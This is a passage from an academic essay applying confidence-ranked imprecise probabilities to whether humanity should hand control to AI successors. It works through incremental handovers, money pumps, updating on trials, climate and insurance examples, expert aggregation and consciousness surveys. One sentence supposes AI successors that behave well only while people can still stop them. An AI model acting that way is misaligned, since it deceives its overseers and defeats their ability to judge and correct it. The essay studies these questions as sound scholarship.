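Inertia favours whichever arrangement is already in place. Hill suggests that this helps explain why governments often fail to carry out reforms that most economists favour. After a crisis such as the fall of communism in Eastern Europe, people may have little confidence in their beliefs, and so may resist a large reform that they would accept if they were surer or if less were at stake. This explanation is theoretical, and people can also resist reform for other reasons, such as that they would lose by it.

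While people remain in control, one admitted prior with *p* below 0.4 is enough to keep them there. Now suppose AI systems already run most institutions, and the choice is between taking control back, which would yield 40, and leaving things as they are, which would yield 100*p*. Under the unanimity rule, people would prefer to take control back only if no admitted prior put *p* above 0.4. The best estimate is 0.7, so they would not have that preference. Even if almost everyone thought the systems worthless, one admitted prior of 0.98 would be enough to rule it out. A maxmin chooser with the wide set would take control back, because the starting point makes no difference to maxmin and 40 still exceeds 2, the lowest expected yield from leaving things as they are.

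With unanimity and inertia, then, the same beliefs favor keeping human control before a transfer and keeping AI control after it. The transfer could happen without anyone approving it. If AI systems kept gaining influence while people deferred the decision, AI control would become the default, and the same uncertainty would then count against restoring human control.

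## Can a handover rejected as a whole be approved in small steps?

People could drift into AI control without approving it, or they could approve it one piece at a time. The confidence rule accepts a trial that hands over 1 per cent of the future. If the trial passes without incident, someone will propose another 1 per cent on the same terms, and then another. The rule rejects a complete handover, but these steps could add up to one, depending on what the decision maker counts as the stakes of each step.

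### One per cent at a time

Suppose the decision maker looks only at what the next step adds. It gains 0.6 if the successors are worthwhile and loses 0.4 if they are not. A loss of 0.4 is small, so the decision maker uses the narrow set, in which *p* is at least 0.5, and the step is worth 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.1. Each later step looks the same, so they approve all hundred and complete a handover that they would have valued at 2 if someone had proposed it whole. Four steps of 25 per cent would also be enough, because each risks a loss of 10, which is still within the range of the narrow set if the decision maker counts from 40 each time.

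Now suppose the stakes depend on the worst total outcome. If *x* is the total share handed over after the proposed step, the worst outcome is 40(1 − *x*) and the value is 40 + *x*(100*p* − 40), where *p* is the lowest probability in the set for those stakes.

| Total share handed over | Worst total outcome | Set used for the total | Value if stakes follow the total | Value if stakes follow each step |
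|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 39.6 | Narrow | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| 25 per cent | 30 | Narrow | 42.5 | 42.5 |
| 26 per cent | 29.6 | Middle | 37.4 | 42.6 |
| 75 per cent | 10 | Middle | 32.5 | 47.5 |
| 76 per cent | 9.6 | Wide | 11.1 | 47.6 |
| 100 per cent | 0 | Wide | 2 | 50 |

A decision maker who counts the total stops at 25 per cent, because the next step would reduce the value from 42.5 to 37.4. The fall is larger than one per cent of the future could cause by itself, because the step takes the worst outcome below 30 and the middle set then applies to all 26 per cent, including the 25 per cent already approved.

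The process stops abruptly because the example's ranking has jumps, but it would also stop with a smooth ranking. If the lowest *p* falls steadily from 0.7 to 0.02, the value is 40 + 30*x* − 68*x*², which is highest at about 22 per cent, and small steps would go no further. Someone who could only choose between keeping control and making one large transfer would accept a transfer of up to 44 per cent, so the way people frame the proposal still matters.

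Hill's 2013 measure supports counting the total, since the worst consequence of the twenty-sixth step is a future worth 29.6, not a loss of 0.4. Even without Hill's model, the total matters because all hundred steps are bets on the same question, so if the successors are worthless, every step loses. Judging the steps one by one ignores this and treats them as unrelated bets. If they were unrelated and each had an even chance of success, the hundred together would yield about 50, with less than a 2 per cent chance of yielding under 40.

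Counting the total makes the verdict on a step depend on earlier steps. The first 25 per cent still matters to later decisions because it remains at risk for as long as nobody knows whether the successors are worthwhile. It is therefore not a sunk cost, and counting it differs from the behaviour criticised in Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009). *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* argues that accepting Ellsberg's choices as rational leads to absurd behaviour, including sensitivity to irrelevant sunk costs.

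Someone also has to track the total put at risk across all the steps. Otherwise, four successive governments could each transfer 25 per cent, count only the share they put at risk themselves, and complete the handover. A decision maker who foresaw this would have to judge the first step as the start of a full handover, so they would use the wide set and refuse to transfer even 1 per cent. The same applies if the early steps would give AI systems enough influence to make later refusals impossible.

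Decision theorists call this kind of foresight sophisticated choice. A sophisticated chooser predicts what they will choose later and takes it as given. A naive chooser picks the plan that looks best now and ignores whether they will stick to it. A resolute chooser adopts a plan, such as a limit of 25 per cent, and keeps to it even if they later want to go further.

### Trades that leave a cautious person worse off

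These differences also matter in an older dispute about whether ambiguity-averse people who make choices one at a time can reach results they would have rejected at the start. Nested sets protect a person who judges each bet on its own from a Dutch book, but that result does not cover someone who looks ahead or learns something between choices.

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, considers two bets on the same unknown proposition, offered one after the other. In Levi's pair of gambles, one wins $55 if a hypothesis is true and loses $45 if it is false, while the other wins $55 if it is false and loses $45 if it is true. Anyone who takes both gains $10 for certain, but a maxmin chooser who considers each gamble alone declines both. Judging the gambles separately leads the chooser to refuse a package they would gladly accept, which is the reverse of approving in steps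 a handover they would reject as a whole.

Elga concludes that perfectly rational people always have sharp probabilities. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that people without them can still make reasonable sequences of decisions. A sophisticated maxmin chooser offered Levi's gambles, for example, foresees that once they hold the first they will want the second, because it turns a possible loss of $45 into a sure gain of $10. They therefore take both.

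Foresight does not help against the trades in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson, 2026). A money pump is a series of offers that leads someone to give up, for no gain, what they could have kept for free. Using numbers from the handover example, suppose that a coin ticket pays 100 if a fair coin lands heads, and a successor ticket pays 100 if the successors are worthwhile. A maxmin chooser with the wide set values the coin ticket at 50 and the successor ticket at 2. They then learn whether the tickets match, meaning that both pay or neither does. Either answer cuts the coin ticket's value from 50 to 2. If the tickets match, the coin ticket pays exactly when the successor ticket does, so it is worth the same. If they don't match, the coin ticket pays exactly when the successors are worthless, and the chance of that could also be as low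 as 0.02.

Suppose this person holds the coin ticket with a small fee. A trader offers to tell them whether the propositions match and then let them swap the coin ticket for a successor ticket with no fee. Alternatively, they can pay a larger fee to hear nothing. Once they hear the answer, the two tickets differ only in the fee, so they will swap. They foresee this, but before hearing the answer they value the successor ticket at only 2. They would therefore pay up to about 48 to hear nothing, although they could keep their original ticket at no extra cost by declining every offer.

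The general proof does not assume maxmin, or even that people have probabilities. It starts with someone who would rather bet on a clear proposition than on an unclear one, and would also rather bet against the clear one than against the unclear one. If the propositions match, bets on the two pay the same, and so do bets against them. If they do not match, there are two cases:

- The person does not prefer the bet on the clear proposition. Their original preference for that bet has then disappeared after both answers.
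- The person does prefer it. A bet against the unclear proposition now pays exactly when that bet does, so they also prefer betting against the unclear proposition to betting against the clear one. Their other original preference has then disappeared after both answers.

Elga and Gustafsson assume that the person can always compare two options, has transitive preferences, and ignores what would have happened in states that the evidence has ruled out. They also assume that a small enough fee does not reverse a preference. A variant of the trades exploits naive choosers, who swap one ticket for another they prefer and later swap that one for a slightly worse version of the first.

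This matters for Hill's rule because an important earlier result, by Larry Epstein and Michel Le Breton, assumed a form of stakes-independence, which confidence rules reject. The new argument doesn't assume this. A person who follows the confidence rule can be exploited at any level of stakes at which they admit more than one value of *p*. The unanimity rule may not avoid this problem, since Gustafsson has argued separately that people with incomplete preferences are also open to money pumps. Elga and Gustafsson acknowledge that it takes a further argument to show that being exploitable is irrational. And a resolute chooser would avoid the loss by planning to keep the coin ticket and then keeping it.

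### Paying not to know

The most troubling part of the example is that the person pays to avoid information. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone with a single prior never expects to lose by getting free information before a decision. They can pick the best option for each possible answer, which is at least as good on average as picking the same option whatever the answer is.

Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that a maxmin chooser may pay to avoid information. Ten black and ten white marbles are divided between two urns, ten in each, but nobody knows how many of each colour are in either urn. A fair coin selects an urn, and a bet wins 3 if a marble drawn from it is black and loses 1 if it is white. Black has a probability of one half, so the bet is worth 1. Once a maxmin chooser learns which urn was selected, they must allow for the possibility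 that all its marbles are white, and they would refuse the bet. They would therefore pay any amount below 1 not to find out.

Bradley and Steele compare this person to a committee whose members each have a single prior. Every member would want the information if they alone controlled the later decision, but they agree to avoid it because they foresee what the committee will do with it. A more permissive rule allows any option unless another does better under every prior. Bradley and Steele prove that learning free evidence is always permissible under this rule, although paying to avoid it may be permissible too. They argue that no plausible rule for imprecise beliefs can do better. A society that used the permissive rule would therefore never have to ignore the free results of a trial of AI successors, as it might under maxmin.

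Others defend maxmin itself. *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi's reply to Al-Najjar and Weinstein, argues that such consequences reflect trade-offs that arise naturally under ambiguity. Hill's *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity* (2020) goes further and denies that maxmin choosers have to refuse free information. The dispute is about dynamic consistency, the requirement that people's preferences over plans agree with the preferences they expect to have when it is time to carry out the plans.

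Hill argues that people need to be consistent in this way only across the situations they actually plan for. In his example, an investor knows that a new drug has a one-third chance of performing normally, but not how the remaining chance divides between good and bad performance. The usual argument against her assumes that she expects to learn only whether the performance is bad. If she thinks she might instead learn nothing, her preference after learning whether the performance is bad can differ from her preference after learning nothing, and whichever preference she holds today will agree with one of the two.

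This reply does not work for the money pump, because the person there knows exactly what they might learn. For such cases Hill proves that a dynamically consistent person's set of priors must be rectangular, meaning that it contains every combination of an admissible probability for each answer and an admissible belief after that answer. A set of this kind cannot produce the investor's Ellsberg-style choices, so agreeing to receive the information must change her beliefs. Hill concludes that people should judge an offer of information by the beliefs they would have after accepting the offer. They will then refuse it only if accepting would mean losing other information they had expected to receive.

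The example of the coin and the successors is a hard case for this defence. Suppose the person agrees to learn whether the propositions match, and keeps the full range of *p* after either answer. In a rectangular set, the probability of heads then also ranges from 0.02 to 0.98 before they hear anything, so they have to doubt a coin they know is fair. Hill's condition for always welcoming the information is that the new set lies within the old one. Here the only rectangular sets within the old one contain a single value of *p*, so the person would have to give up ambiguity altogether. Neither change would be a response to evidence about the coin or the successors.

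### What trials can teach

The hundred steps so far have taught the decision maker nothing, although the usual reason for proceeding in small steps is to learn from them. The standard way to revise a credal set is to update it prior by prior, applying Bayes' rule to each member and collecting the results. If *L* is the probability of the observed result when the successors are worthwhile, divided by its probability when they are not, then

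new odds = old odds × *L*

At *p* = 0.02 the odds that the successors are worthwhile are 1 to 49, and at *p* = 0.4 they are 2 to 3. The prior of 0.02 therefore blocks the handover until the evidence is about 33 times more likely if the successors are worthwhile than if they are not. For *p* = 0.3, the lowest value in the middle set, a ratio of about 1.6 is enough. If each trial independently produces a result that is twice as likely with worthwhile successors, one trial is enough for the middle set, but six are required for the wide set, because five raise 0.02 only to 0.395.

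These figures assume that the evidence means the same thing under every prior. If someone thinks a machine would behave the same way whether or not it was conscious, and their doubt is entirely about consciousness, then *L* is 1 and *p* stays at 0.02 after any number of trials. A less extreme sceptic might accept that behaviour reveals aims. Suppose they put the chance of consciousness at 0.025 and the chance of good aims at 0.8, and treat the two as independent, so that *p* is 0.02. Even conclusive evidence of good aims would raise *p* only to 0.025. Small trials are also weak evidence for someone who suspects that the successors would behave well only while people could still stop them.

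Complete ignorance makes the problem worse. Hill (2022), in *Updating confidence in beliefs*, imagines a venture capitalist who knows nothing about a revolutionary drug and so includes every prior about its cure rate in her set. She then sees 100 patients treated, of whom 75 recover. Prior-by-prior updating leaves her with practically every probability from 0 to 1 that the next patient will recover, because her set includes priors so concentrated on low cure rates that 75 recoveries barely change them. Maximum likelihood updating instead keeps only the priors that made the observed result most probable. It gives the next patient a 0.75 probability of recovery, but after a single recovery, it would make her certain that the next patient will recover.

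Hill proposes a rule between these extremes: keep the conditional beliefs held with most confidence, and give up only those held with less. On learning that an event *E* has occurred, the decision maker takes each set *C* in the confidence ranking and keeps

{*P* in *C* : *P*(*E*) ≥ ρ(*C*)}

They then update the surviving priors by Bayes' rule. The threshold ρ is lower for larger sets, since a person needs stronger grounds to be highly confident in dismissing a prior. If no prior in a set survives, they drop the set and rely on the larger ones.

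The earlier draft, Hill's *Updating Confidence in Beliefs* (2019), illustrates this with a coin. Someone believes that the coin is fair and that its bias never changes, then sees 75 heads in 100 tosses. A fair coin would give exactly that number in about one of every five million runs of 100 tosses. Under Bayes' rule, applied to their original prior, they must keep both beliefs and accept that something extraordinary has happened. Under Hill's rule, they can give up whichever belief they hold with less confidence. They conclude that the coin favours heads if they are surer that its bias is constant, or that its bias has changed if they are surer that it is fair now.

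The rule gives up full dynamic consistency, because people may abandon the conditional beliefs on which they based their plans. Hill defends this with the example of a drug whose trials alternate perfectly between success and failure 10,000 times. Someone who had assumed the trials were independent would, by Bayes' rule, still give the next patient an even chance of success. It would be more sensible to doubt the assumption and expect the pattern to continue. Hill thinks dynamic consistency is most plausible when people know in advance exactly what they might learn. In those cases, he thinks, they will usually be confident enough in their conditional beliefs for his rule to agree with Bayes'.

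Under Hill's rule, the venture capitalist can be highly confident that the next patient has at least a 0.25 chance of recovery, and less confident that the chance is at least 0.6. She therefore learns more slowly as the stakes of a decision rise, and when they are extremely high, she may choose as though she had learned nothing.

The same can happen with a handover. Suppose that a trial's good result had a probability of 0.66 if the successors are worthwhile and 0.02 if they are not, so that *L* is 33. With a threshold of 0.1 for the narrow and middle sets, all their priors survive, and their lowest values of *p* rise to about 0.97 and 0.93 respectively. In the wide set, the prior *p* = 0.02 gave the result a probability of about 0.033, so it survives a threshold of 0.01 and rises to just over 0.4. The full handover is then worth about 40.2, slightly more than human control.

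The wide set could also include a prior that starts at *p* = 0.02 but gives the good result a probability of 0.66 whether or not the successors are worthwhile. Hill's rule removes priors that predicted the evidence badly, but this one predicted it better than any other prior in the set, so it survives any threshold that leaves the wide set with at least one prior. It also stays at 0.02, because the result is equally likely under it either way, and the full handover is therefore worth 2 again. Before the trial, the best share to hand over was 25 per cent. After it, the decision maker can still rely on the middle set for shares up to 75 per cent, and handing over 75 per cent is worth about 80. The wide set applies to larger shares, so they would not hand over the last quarter however much more good behaviour they observed.

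## How can evidence settle which priors deserve more confidence?

What a decision maker can learn from a trial depends on their initial confidence ranking, which the handover example simply stipulates. A real ranking would need a reason to include *p* = 0.35 in the middle set but not the narrow one. Statisticians, climate scientists and insurers have ways of finding such reasons. Repeated observations of the same process can largely determine the ranking. Without them, it depends more on the judgement of whoever builds it.

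### Intervals from repeated observations

Suppose a new drug has cured 7 of its first 10 patients. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the cure rate comes from a procedure that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 samples. Capturing it more often requires wider intervals, so the intervals for higher confidence levels contain those for lower ones, like the nested intervals for Hill's component that might fail under extreme conditions. The table uses the score method, a standard formula for proportions.

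| Statistical confidence level | 7 cures in 10 patients | 70 cures in 100 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 0.44 to 0.87 | 0.62 to 0.77 |
| 95 per cent | 0.40 to 0.89 | 0.60 to 0.78 |
| 99 per cent | 0.32 to 0.92 | 0.57 to 0.80 |
| 99.9 per cent | 0.25 to 0.94 | 0.54 to 0.83 |

The cure rate is 0.7 in both samples. With 100 patients, even the widest interval stays above 0.5. With ten patients, the lower bound falls just below 0.4 at the 95 per cent level, so we could rely on the judgement that the rate exceeds 0.4 only in decisions that require less confidence.

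Here the data determine the ranking almost completely, but the analyst still has to choose a formula and assume that the patients are alike in the relevant respects and that their recoveries are independent. A more conservative formula widens the 95 per cent interval for ten patients to between 0.35 and 0.93. The method also requires a sample of past cases, and nobody has one for handovers to AI successors.

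### Distance from a best estimate

Someone who has a best estimate but no sample can build the sets by distance. Hill (2026), in *Confidence, aggregation and decision*, describes rankings in which the set at confidence level *r* is

C(*r*) = {*Q* : *w* × d(*Q*, *P*\*) ≤ *r*}

*P*\* is the best estimate, d measures how far another prior *Q* is from it, and *w* is a positive weight. The set is a ball around the best estimate that grows as *r* rises. A larger *w* makes every ball smaller, which suits an estimate with more evidence behind it. One common choice for d is relative entropy:

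R(*Q*, *P*\*) = sum over all states *s* of *Q*(*s*) ln(*Q*(*s*)/*P*\*(*s*))

With two states, this is the formula behind Hansen and Sargent's penalties. Reverse relative entropy swaps the two priors and uses R(*P*\*, *Q*). If the best estimate is 0.7 and *w* is 1, lower values of *p* enter the ranking at these levels:

| Value of *p* | Relative entropy | Reverse relative entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
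| 0.4 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 0.02 | 1.09 | 2.13 |
| 0 | 1.20 | Never |

The two measures give nearly the same results for moderate values but different results for extreme ones. Under relative entropy, certainty that the successors would be worthless enters the set soon after *p* = 0.02, but under the reverse measure it never enters, however high the level. A technical choice between two formulas can therefore determine whether the most extreme prior counts in the largest decisions.

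Evidence can determine the weight *w*, at least when there is a sample. If a fraction *P*\* of *n* observations were successes, those observations are exp(−*n* R(*P*\*, *Q*)) times as probable under a rival value *Q* as under *P*\*, so *n* acts as *w* in a ranking based on the reverse measure. After 7 cures in 10, for example, the results are about 0.16 times as probable under a cure rate of 0.4 as under a rate of 0.7. After 70 in 100, the factor is about one in a hundred million. Without a sample, someone has to choose *w*, which determines how quickly the sets spread.

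### Likelihood and confidence in climate reports

Climate scientists often report on questions for which no simple sample exists. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that summarises climate research for governments, grades many of its findings for both likelihood and confidence. A likelihood term gives a range of probabilities. "Likely" means at least 66 per cent, "very likely" at least 90 per cent and "virtually certain" at least 99 per cent. A confidence term, on a five-step scale from very low to very high, reflects the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and how far it agrees. Under the panel's guidance, authors should not interpret confidence as a probability or confuse it with statistical confidence. They may also assign different confidence levels to the same combination of evidence and agreement, so the grade is partly a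 judgement.

Hill uses the panel's 2021 findings on equilibrium climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Its best estimate was 3°C, along with three graded statements:

- The sensitivity is likely between 2.5 and 4°C (high confidence).
- It is virtually certain to be above 1.5°C (high confidence).
- It is very likely below 5°C (medium confidence).

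Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2017), in *Climate change assessments*, show how such findings can come from a nested family of sets. The report's writers sort probability distributions for the sensitivity into tiers, from the most plausible to those that the research more or less rules out. The smallest set contains only the top tier, and each larger set adds the next tier down. If the top tier has two distributions and the second has three, the first set contains two distributions and the second contains five. For each set, they can report whatever all its distributions have in common.

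A reader can reconstruct the sets of probabilities from the published statements alone. The high-confidence set contains every distribution that satisfies the first two statements. The medium-confidence set contains only those that also satisfy the third, because anyone who holds a judgement with high confidence also holds it with medium confidence. Suppose a policy would be disastrous if the sensitivity were 5°C or more. The probability of this could be as high as 34 per cent under the high-confidence set, since the first statement leaves that much outside its range, but is at most 10 per cent under the medium-confidence set. A policy maker who decides which confidence level the policy requires therefore also decides which figure to plan for.

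New evidence can change the sets without changing their confidence levels. In 2013 the panel gave a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5°C with high confidence. Its 2021 range, also given with high confidence, was half as wide.

Bradley and Hill's proposals would change the panel's practice slightly. Hill recommends that the panel attach confidence to a complete likelihood statement, not to a finding that has no likelihood yet, and that it report the same quantity at several levels of confidence. In *Combining probability with qualitative degree-of-certainty metrics in assessment* (2018), Helgeson, Bradley and Hill tried to clarify how the confidence and likelihood scales relate, so that findings would be consistent and easier to use. A published comment recommended against adopting their scheme, and they replied in *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment* (2025).

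### Giving "high confidence" a common meaning

Two teams of scientists may both report high confidence but mean different things by it. Hill (2019), in *Confidence in Belief, Weight of Evidence and Uncertainty Reporting*, proposes a scale that would let them check whether they mean the same thing. The scale uses John Maynard Keynes's distinction between the balance of evidence, which is the direction it points in, and its weight, which is how much of it there is. One black ball in two draws has the same balance as half a million in a million draws, but far less weight.

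Ordinary probabilities already have a common scale. If Ann and Bob both give an event a probability of 0.25, each can compare it with drawing a red ball from an urn of 5 red and 15 blue balls. They give that draw the same probability because of the philosopher David Lewis's Principal Principle. In the simple form that Hill needs, the principle is that someone who knows that the chance of an event is *x*, and knows nothing else relevant, should believe to degree *x* that it will happen.

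Hill's scale for confidence uses an urn of 20 red and blue balls in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball 2*n* times, replacing it each time, and exactly *n* of the draws are red. Point *n* on the scale is the judgement that the next ball drawn has at least a 0.4 probability of being red. As *n* rises, the balance of the evidence stays the same but its weight grows. To report their confidence in another judgement, an adviser finds the value of *n* at which they would be equally confident in the judgement about the urn. Hill justifies this with a new version of Lewis's principle, under which a rational person holds one judgement with more confidence than another if the only available information supports the first with objectively more weight. Everyone who follows the principle puts the points on the scale in the same order, so two advisers who both answer "five" mean the same level of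 confidence.

The scale would suit the handover, since that decision also depends on whether a probability exceeds 0.4. An adviser might be as sure of that as they would be about the urn after two draws, or after a hundred. The policy maker learns from the answer how confident the adviser is, but not whether the evidence justifies that confidence.

It is also unclear whether the weight of arguments about consciousness can be compared with a number of draws from an urn. Hill leaves open whether weight of evidence can rank every pair of judgements, and suggests restricting the scale to judgements that it can rank. One account ranks every pair by treating all compositions of the urn as equally probable at first, updating on the draws, and using each judgement's resulting probability as its weight. The probability that at least 8 of the 20 balls are red is then about 0.68 after two draws, 0.81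 after ten and 0.996 after a hundred. But this account depends on a single starting prior, which people who use sets of priors were trying to avoid.

### Ranking hurricane models

Insurers face a similar problem when computer models disagree. Companies that cover hurricane damage in the United States buy predictions from specialist firms such as Risk Management Solutions, which combines 13 models. A Florida commission once assessed the industry with 972. Some of the models rest on incompatible hypotheses. For example, one group is based on the hypothesis that the quiet hurricane seasons of the 1970s and 1980s were due to a natural oscillation that could return, and another on the hypothesis that they were due to airborne particles, mostly from volcanoes, that cooled the sea.

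The usual solution is to score the models on how well they reproduce past storms and take a weighted average. Roussos, Bradley and Frigg (2021), in *Making confident decisions with model ensembles*, object that the average hides the disagreement and that the scores are unreliable. Usable records cover at most 120 years, whereas British regulators require insurers to hold enough capital to expect ruin no more than once in 200 years. Experts also disagree about which of the many scoring rules to use. Underwriters who distrust the average sometimes raise it by a factor they choose themselves.

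Their alternative starts from a simplified case with ten models. Each model gives a probability that a hurricane will strike Fort Lauderdale in 2021, and a scoring rule ranks the models. The insurer starts with the best model, which gives 0.0070, and adds the others one at a time in order of rank. At each step, the insurer takes the interval that spans the probabilities included so far. This produces ten nested sets, the last of which runs from 0.0061 to 0.0092.

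The insurer then groups these sets into levels, at first treating those built from up to four models as low confidence, five to seven as medium, and eight to ten as high. But the modellers have doubts about the eighth model, designed for another region, so the insurer decides that adding it should not be enough to reach high confidence and moves the eight-model set to medium. For any decision, it uses the narrowest set at the level required.

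The contract pays $100,000 if the hurricane strikes. The premium has to cover the expected payout and $5,000 for the cost of the capital the insurer must hold. The insurer considers the stakes moderately high and requires medium confidence. Maxmin uses the top of the interval because a higher probability of a hurricane is worse for the insurer.

| Method | Probability used | Minimum premium |
|---|---|---|
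| Low confidence | 0.0070 | $5,700 |
| Weighted average | 0.0072 | $5,720 |
| Medium confidence (0.0068 to 0.0076) | 0.0076 | $5,760 |
| High confidence (0.0061 to 0.0091) | 0.0091 | $5,910 |
| Average doubled for safety | 0.0144 | $6,440 |

The confidence rule therefore gives a premium $40 higher than the average does and $680 lower than doubling does. If the insurer sells 20 such contracts against the same capital, the minimum premiums are $970 with the average, $1,010 with medium confidence and $1,690 with doubling. Roussos and colleagues regard the $680 difference as money lost to unjustified caution. Their view is fair only if the ten models cover the serious possibilities, which the example assumes.

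Moving the eighth model raises the high-confidence premium from $5,860 to $5,910 but does not change the medium-confidence premium, because the narrowest medium set comes from the first five models either way. The method of building the sets matters more. For cases where nobody can rank the models, the same paper suggests weighting them equally, centring the sets on the plain mean, and using the central 50 and 80 per cent of a bell curve fitted to the results. The mean of the ten results is about 0.0077, so the premium at the lowest confidence level is $5,772, which is more than the medium-confidence premium under the earlier method. At the next two levels it is about $5,838 and $5,898.

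Sometimes even this is unreasonable, because the models share too many assumptions or leave out something important. Roussos and colleagues then recommend using the full range of results but assigning it only low confidence. A decision that requires high confidence would need a wider set of probabilities than the models can support, perhaps every probability from 0 to 1. The IPCC handles a similar worry by lowering the probability. It reports a range that covers 90 per cent of its models' results as only "likely". Roussos and colleagues would prefer it to report the range as "very likely" with medium confidence and "likely" with high confidence, which would keep doubts about the models separate from the probabilities.

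In *Policymaking under scientific uncertainty* (2020), Roussos assigns these choices to different people. An insurer's scientists supply the probabilities, its senior managers decide how to measure the stakes, and its shareholders' appetite for uncertainty determines the cautiousness coefficient. But the scientists have to set the boundaries between confidence levels together with the people who make decisions about hurricanes and earthquakes, because "high confidence" has to mean the same thing for both. The division between experts and policy makers is therefore less clean than Hill's proposal suggests.

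### Combining experts who disagree

Hill's *Confidence, consensus and aggregation* (2025) gives a rule for merging experts' confidence rankings. It is based on the principle that the more confident people are in a belief, the less willing they are to compromise on it. Each expert sets aside the judgements they hold with least confidence. If everyone's remaining judgements are consistent with each other, they form a consensus. There are usually many ways to reach one, depending on how much each expert gives up.

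To compare these compromises, Hill gives each prior an implausibility for each expert, which is the lowest level of confidence at which the prior belongs to that expert's set. The group's figure combines the individual ones:

ι(*P*) = A(ι₁(*P*), …, ιₙ(*P*))

A can be the average, the maximum, the minimum or another function. The prior or priors with the lowest combined figure form the centre of the group's ranking, and every other prior enters at the level equal to its combined figure.

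Hill illustrates the rule with two central bankers considering a rise in interest rates. Laura is an expert on the labour market and Ray on real estate. The table gives their probabilities that the rise would have only a limited effect on each sector and on both.

| Limited effect on | Laura | Ray | Equal-weight average | Hill's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour market | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
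| Real estate | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Both sectors | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.40 |

Laura and Ray agree on 0.09 as the figure for both sectors, so any weighted average leaves it unchanged. But they agree by accident, because Laura is pessimistic about real estate and Ray about the labour market, the

 subject each knows less well. Averaging also gives Laura the same weight on both sectors. Hill shows that averaging is a special case of the new rule, in which each expert is equally confident about every issue.

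The last column uses the average for A and assumes that each expert is three times as confident about their own sector as the other expert is, and that both have very little confidence in their figure for the two sectors together. The rule then moves each sector's probability towards the specialist's figure. If both probabilities are 0.7, the probability of a limited effect on both sectors must be at least 0.4, so the group gives up its joint figure of 0.09. If Laura and Ray also believe that the two effects are independent, the joint probability is 0.49. With either 0.4 or 0.49, the committee has much more reason to raise rates than it would using the average.

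The rule's results are harder to accept when one expert disagrees with all the others and is very sure. In the handover example, ninety-nine advisers put *p* at 0.7 and one puts it at 0.02. Suppose a value's implausibility to each adviser is the square of its distance from their own estimate, multiplied by a weight for how sure they are, and each of the ninety-nine has a weight of 1. The centre of the group's ranking then depends on the outlier's weight and on the choice of A.

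| Outlier's weight | Average | Maximum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.02 and 0.7 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.02 and 0.7 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.02 and 0.7 |

With the average, the outlier must be more than 78 times as sure as each colleague to bring the centre below 0.4. With the maximum, a weight of about 0.62 is enough, regardless of the number of colleagues. With the minimum, even the smallest set contains *p* = 0.02, however unsure the outlier is, so a maxmin chooser would refuse the 1 per cent trial as well as the full handover. Hill's main theorem derives the rule from a requirement that the group keep whatever every relevant consensus supports. It does not select any of these three options for A, which is determined by the group's own preferences.

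If the outlier refuses to set anything aside, every consensus must include *p* = 0.02. Under the average or the maximum, that value becomes the group's best estimate, although ninety-nine people reject it. Two such advisers with different figures would make consensus impossible, a case that one of Hill's axioms excludes.

The average also has an odd effect on the wider sets. If the outlier has a weight of 10, the value 0.4 enters the group's ranking at a level of about 0.104, compared with 0.098 if the outlier had agreed with everyone else. The group is therefore slightly more confident that *p* exceeds 0.4 because of someone who thinks it is 0.02. The outlier rejects 0.4 as far too high, and averaging adds this to the case against 0.4 regardless of whether the value is rejected as too high or too low. Hill also allows averages with a constant subtracted. Subtracting the centre's own combined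 figure lowers the level to about 0.062, which is more sensible, but the constant then has to depend on how far apart the advisers are.

These results assume that one person's confidence can be compared with another's. Hill suggests using the urn scale for this, which would let a very sure outlier show how much evidence they claim to have. Alternatively, a chief scientific adviser could assign the weights after examining each person's expertise, so that nobody would gain influence merely by sounding certain. The adviser would also have to ask whether the ninety-nine reached their opinions independently. If they all rely on the same few studies, averaging counts those studies ninety-nine times. If the ninety-nine were instead counted as a single opinion, the outlier would need a weight of only about 0.79 to bring the centre down to 0.4.

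## What evidence could rank views about AI successors?

The ninety-nine advisers and their outlier are invented, but researchers have begun to collect real opinions about machine consciousness. *p* depends both on whether AI successors would be conscious and on whether conscious successors would pursue anything valuable, and there is much less evidence on the second question. Nobody appears to have published a confidence ranking of views about AI succession. The existing figures are enough to build a rough one, but large parts of it would depend on judgement.

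### What the surveys asked

In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers who had published at leading AI venues and 825 US adults for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). The invitation to researchers did not reveal the topic, which made it less likely that only enthusiasts would reply, but only about 6 per cent of those invited took part. The survey defined subjective experience as having a point of view from which to perceive things and to feel, for example, pleasure or pain. The median researcher saw a 1 per cent chance that an AI system with subjective experience already existed, a 25 per cent chance that one would exist by 2034, and a 70 per cent chance by 2100. For 2100, a quarter of the researchers put the chance at 30 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at 95 per cent or more.

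For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed a smaller and more specialised group of 67 people, including philosophers, professional forecasters and people who study digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median participant gave a 90 per cent probability that digital minds are possible in principle and a 73 per cent probability that someone will eventually create one. Only eight of the 66 who answered the second question put it below 50 per cent. However, they recruited partly through digital minds research groups and AI safety organisations, and Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who find digital minds plausible or important.

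*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, about 3 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that current AI systems were conscious, and 82 per cent rejected or leaned against it. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) cites a newer survey by Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers, mainly about infant consciousness, which asked respondents which groups contain some conscious members. Six per cent selected current AI systems and 39 per cent selected future ones.

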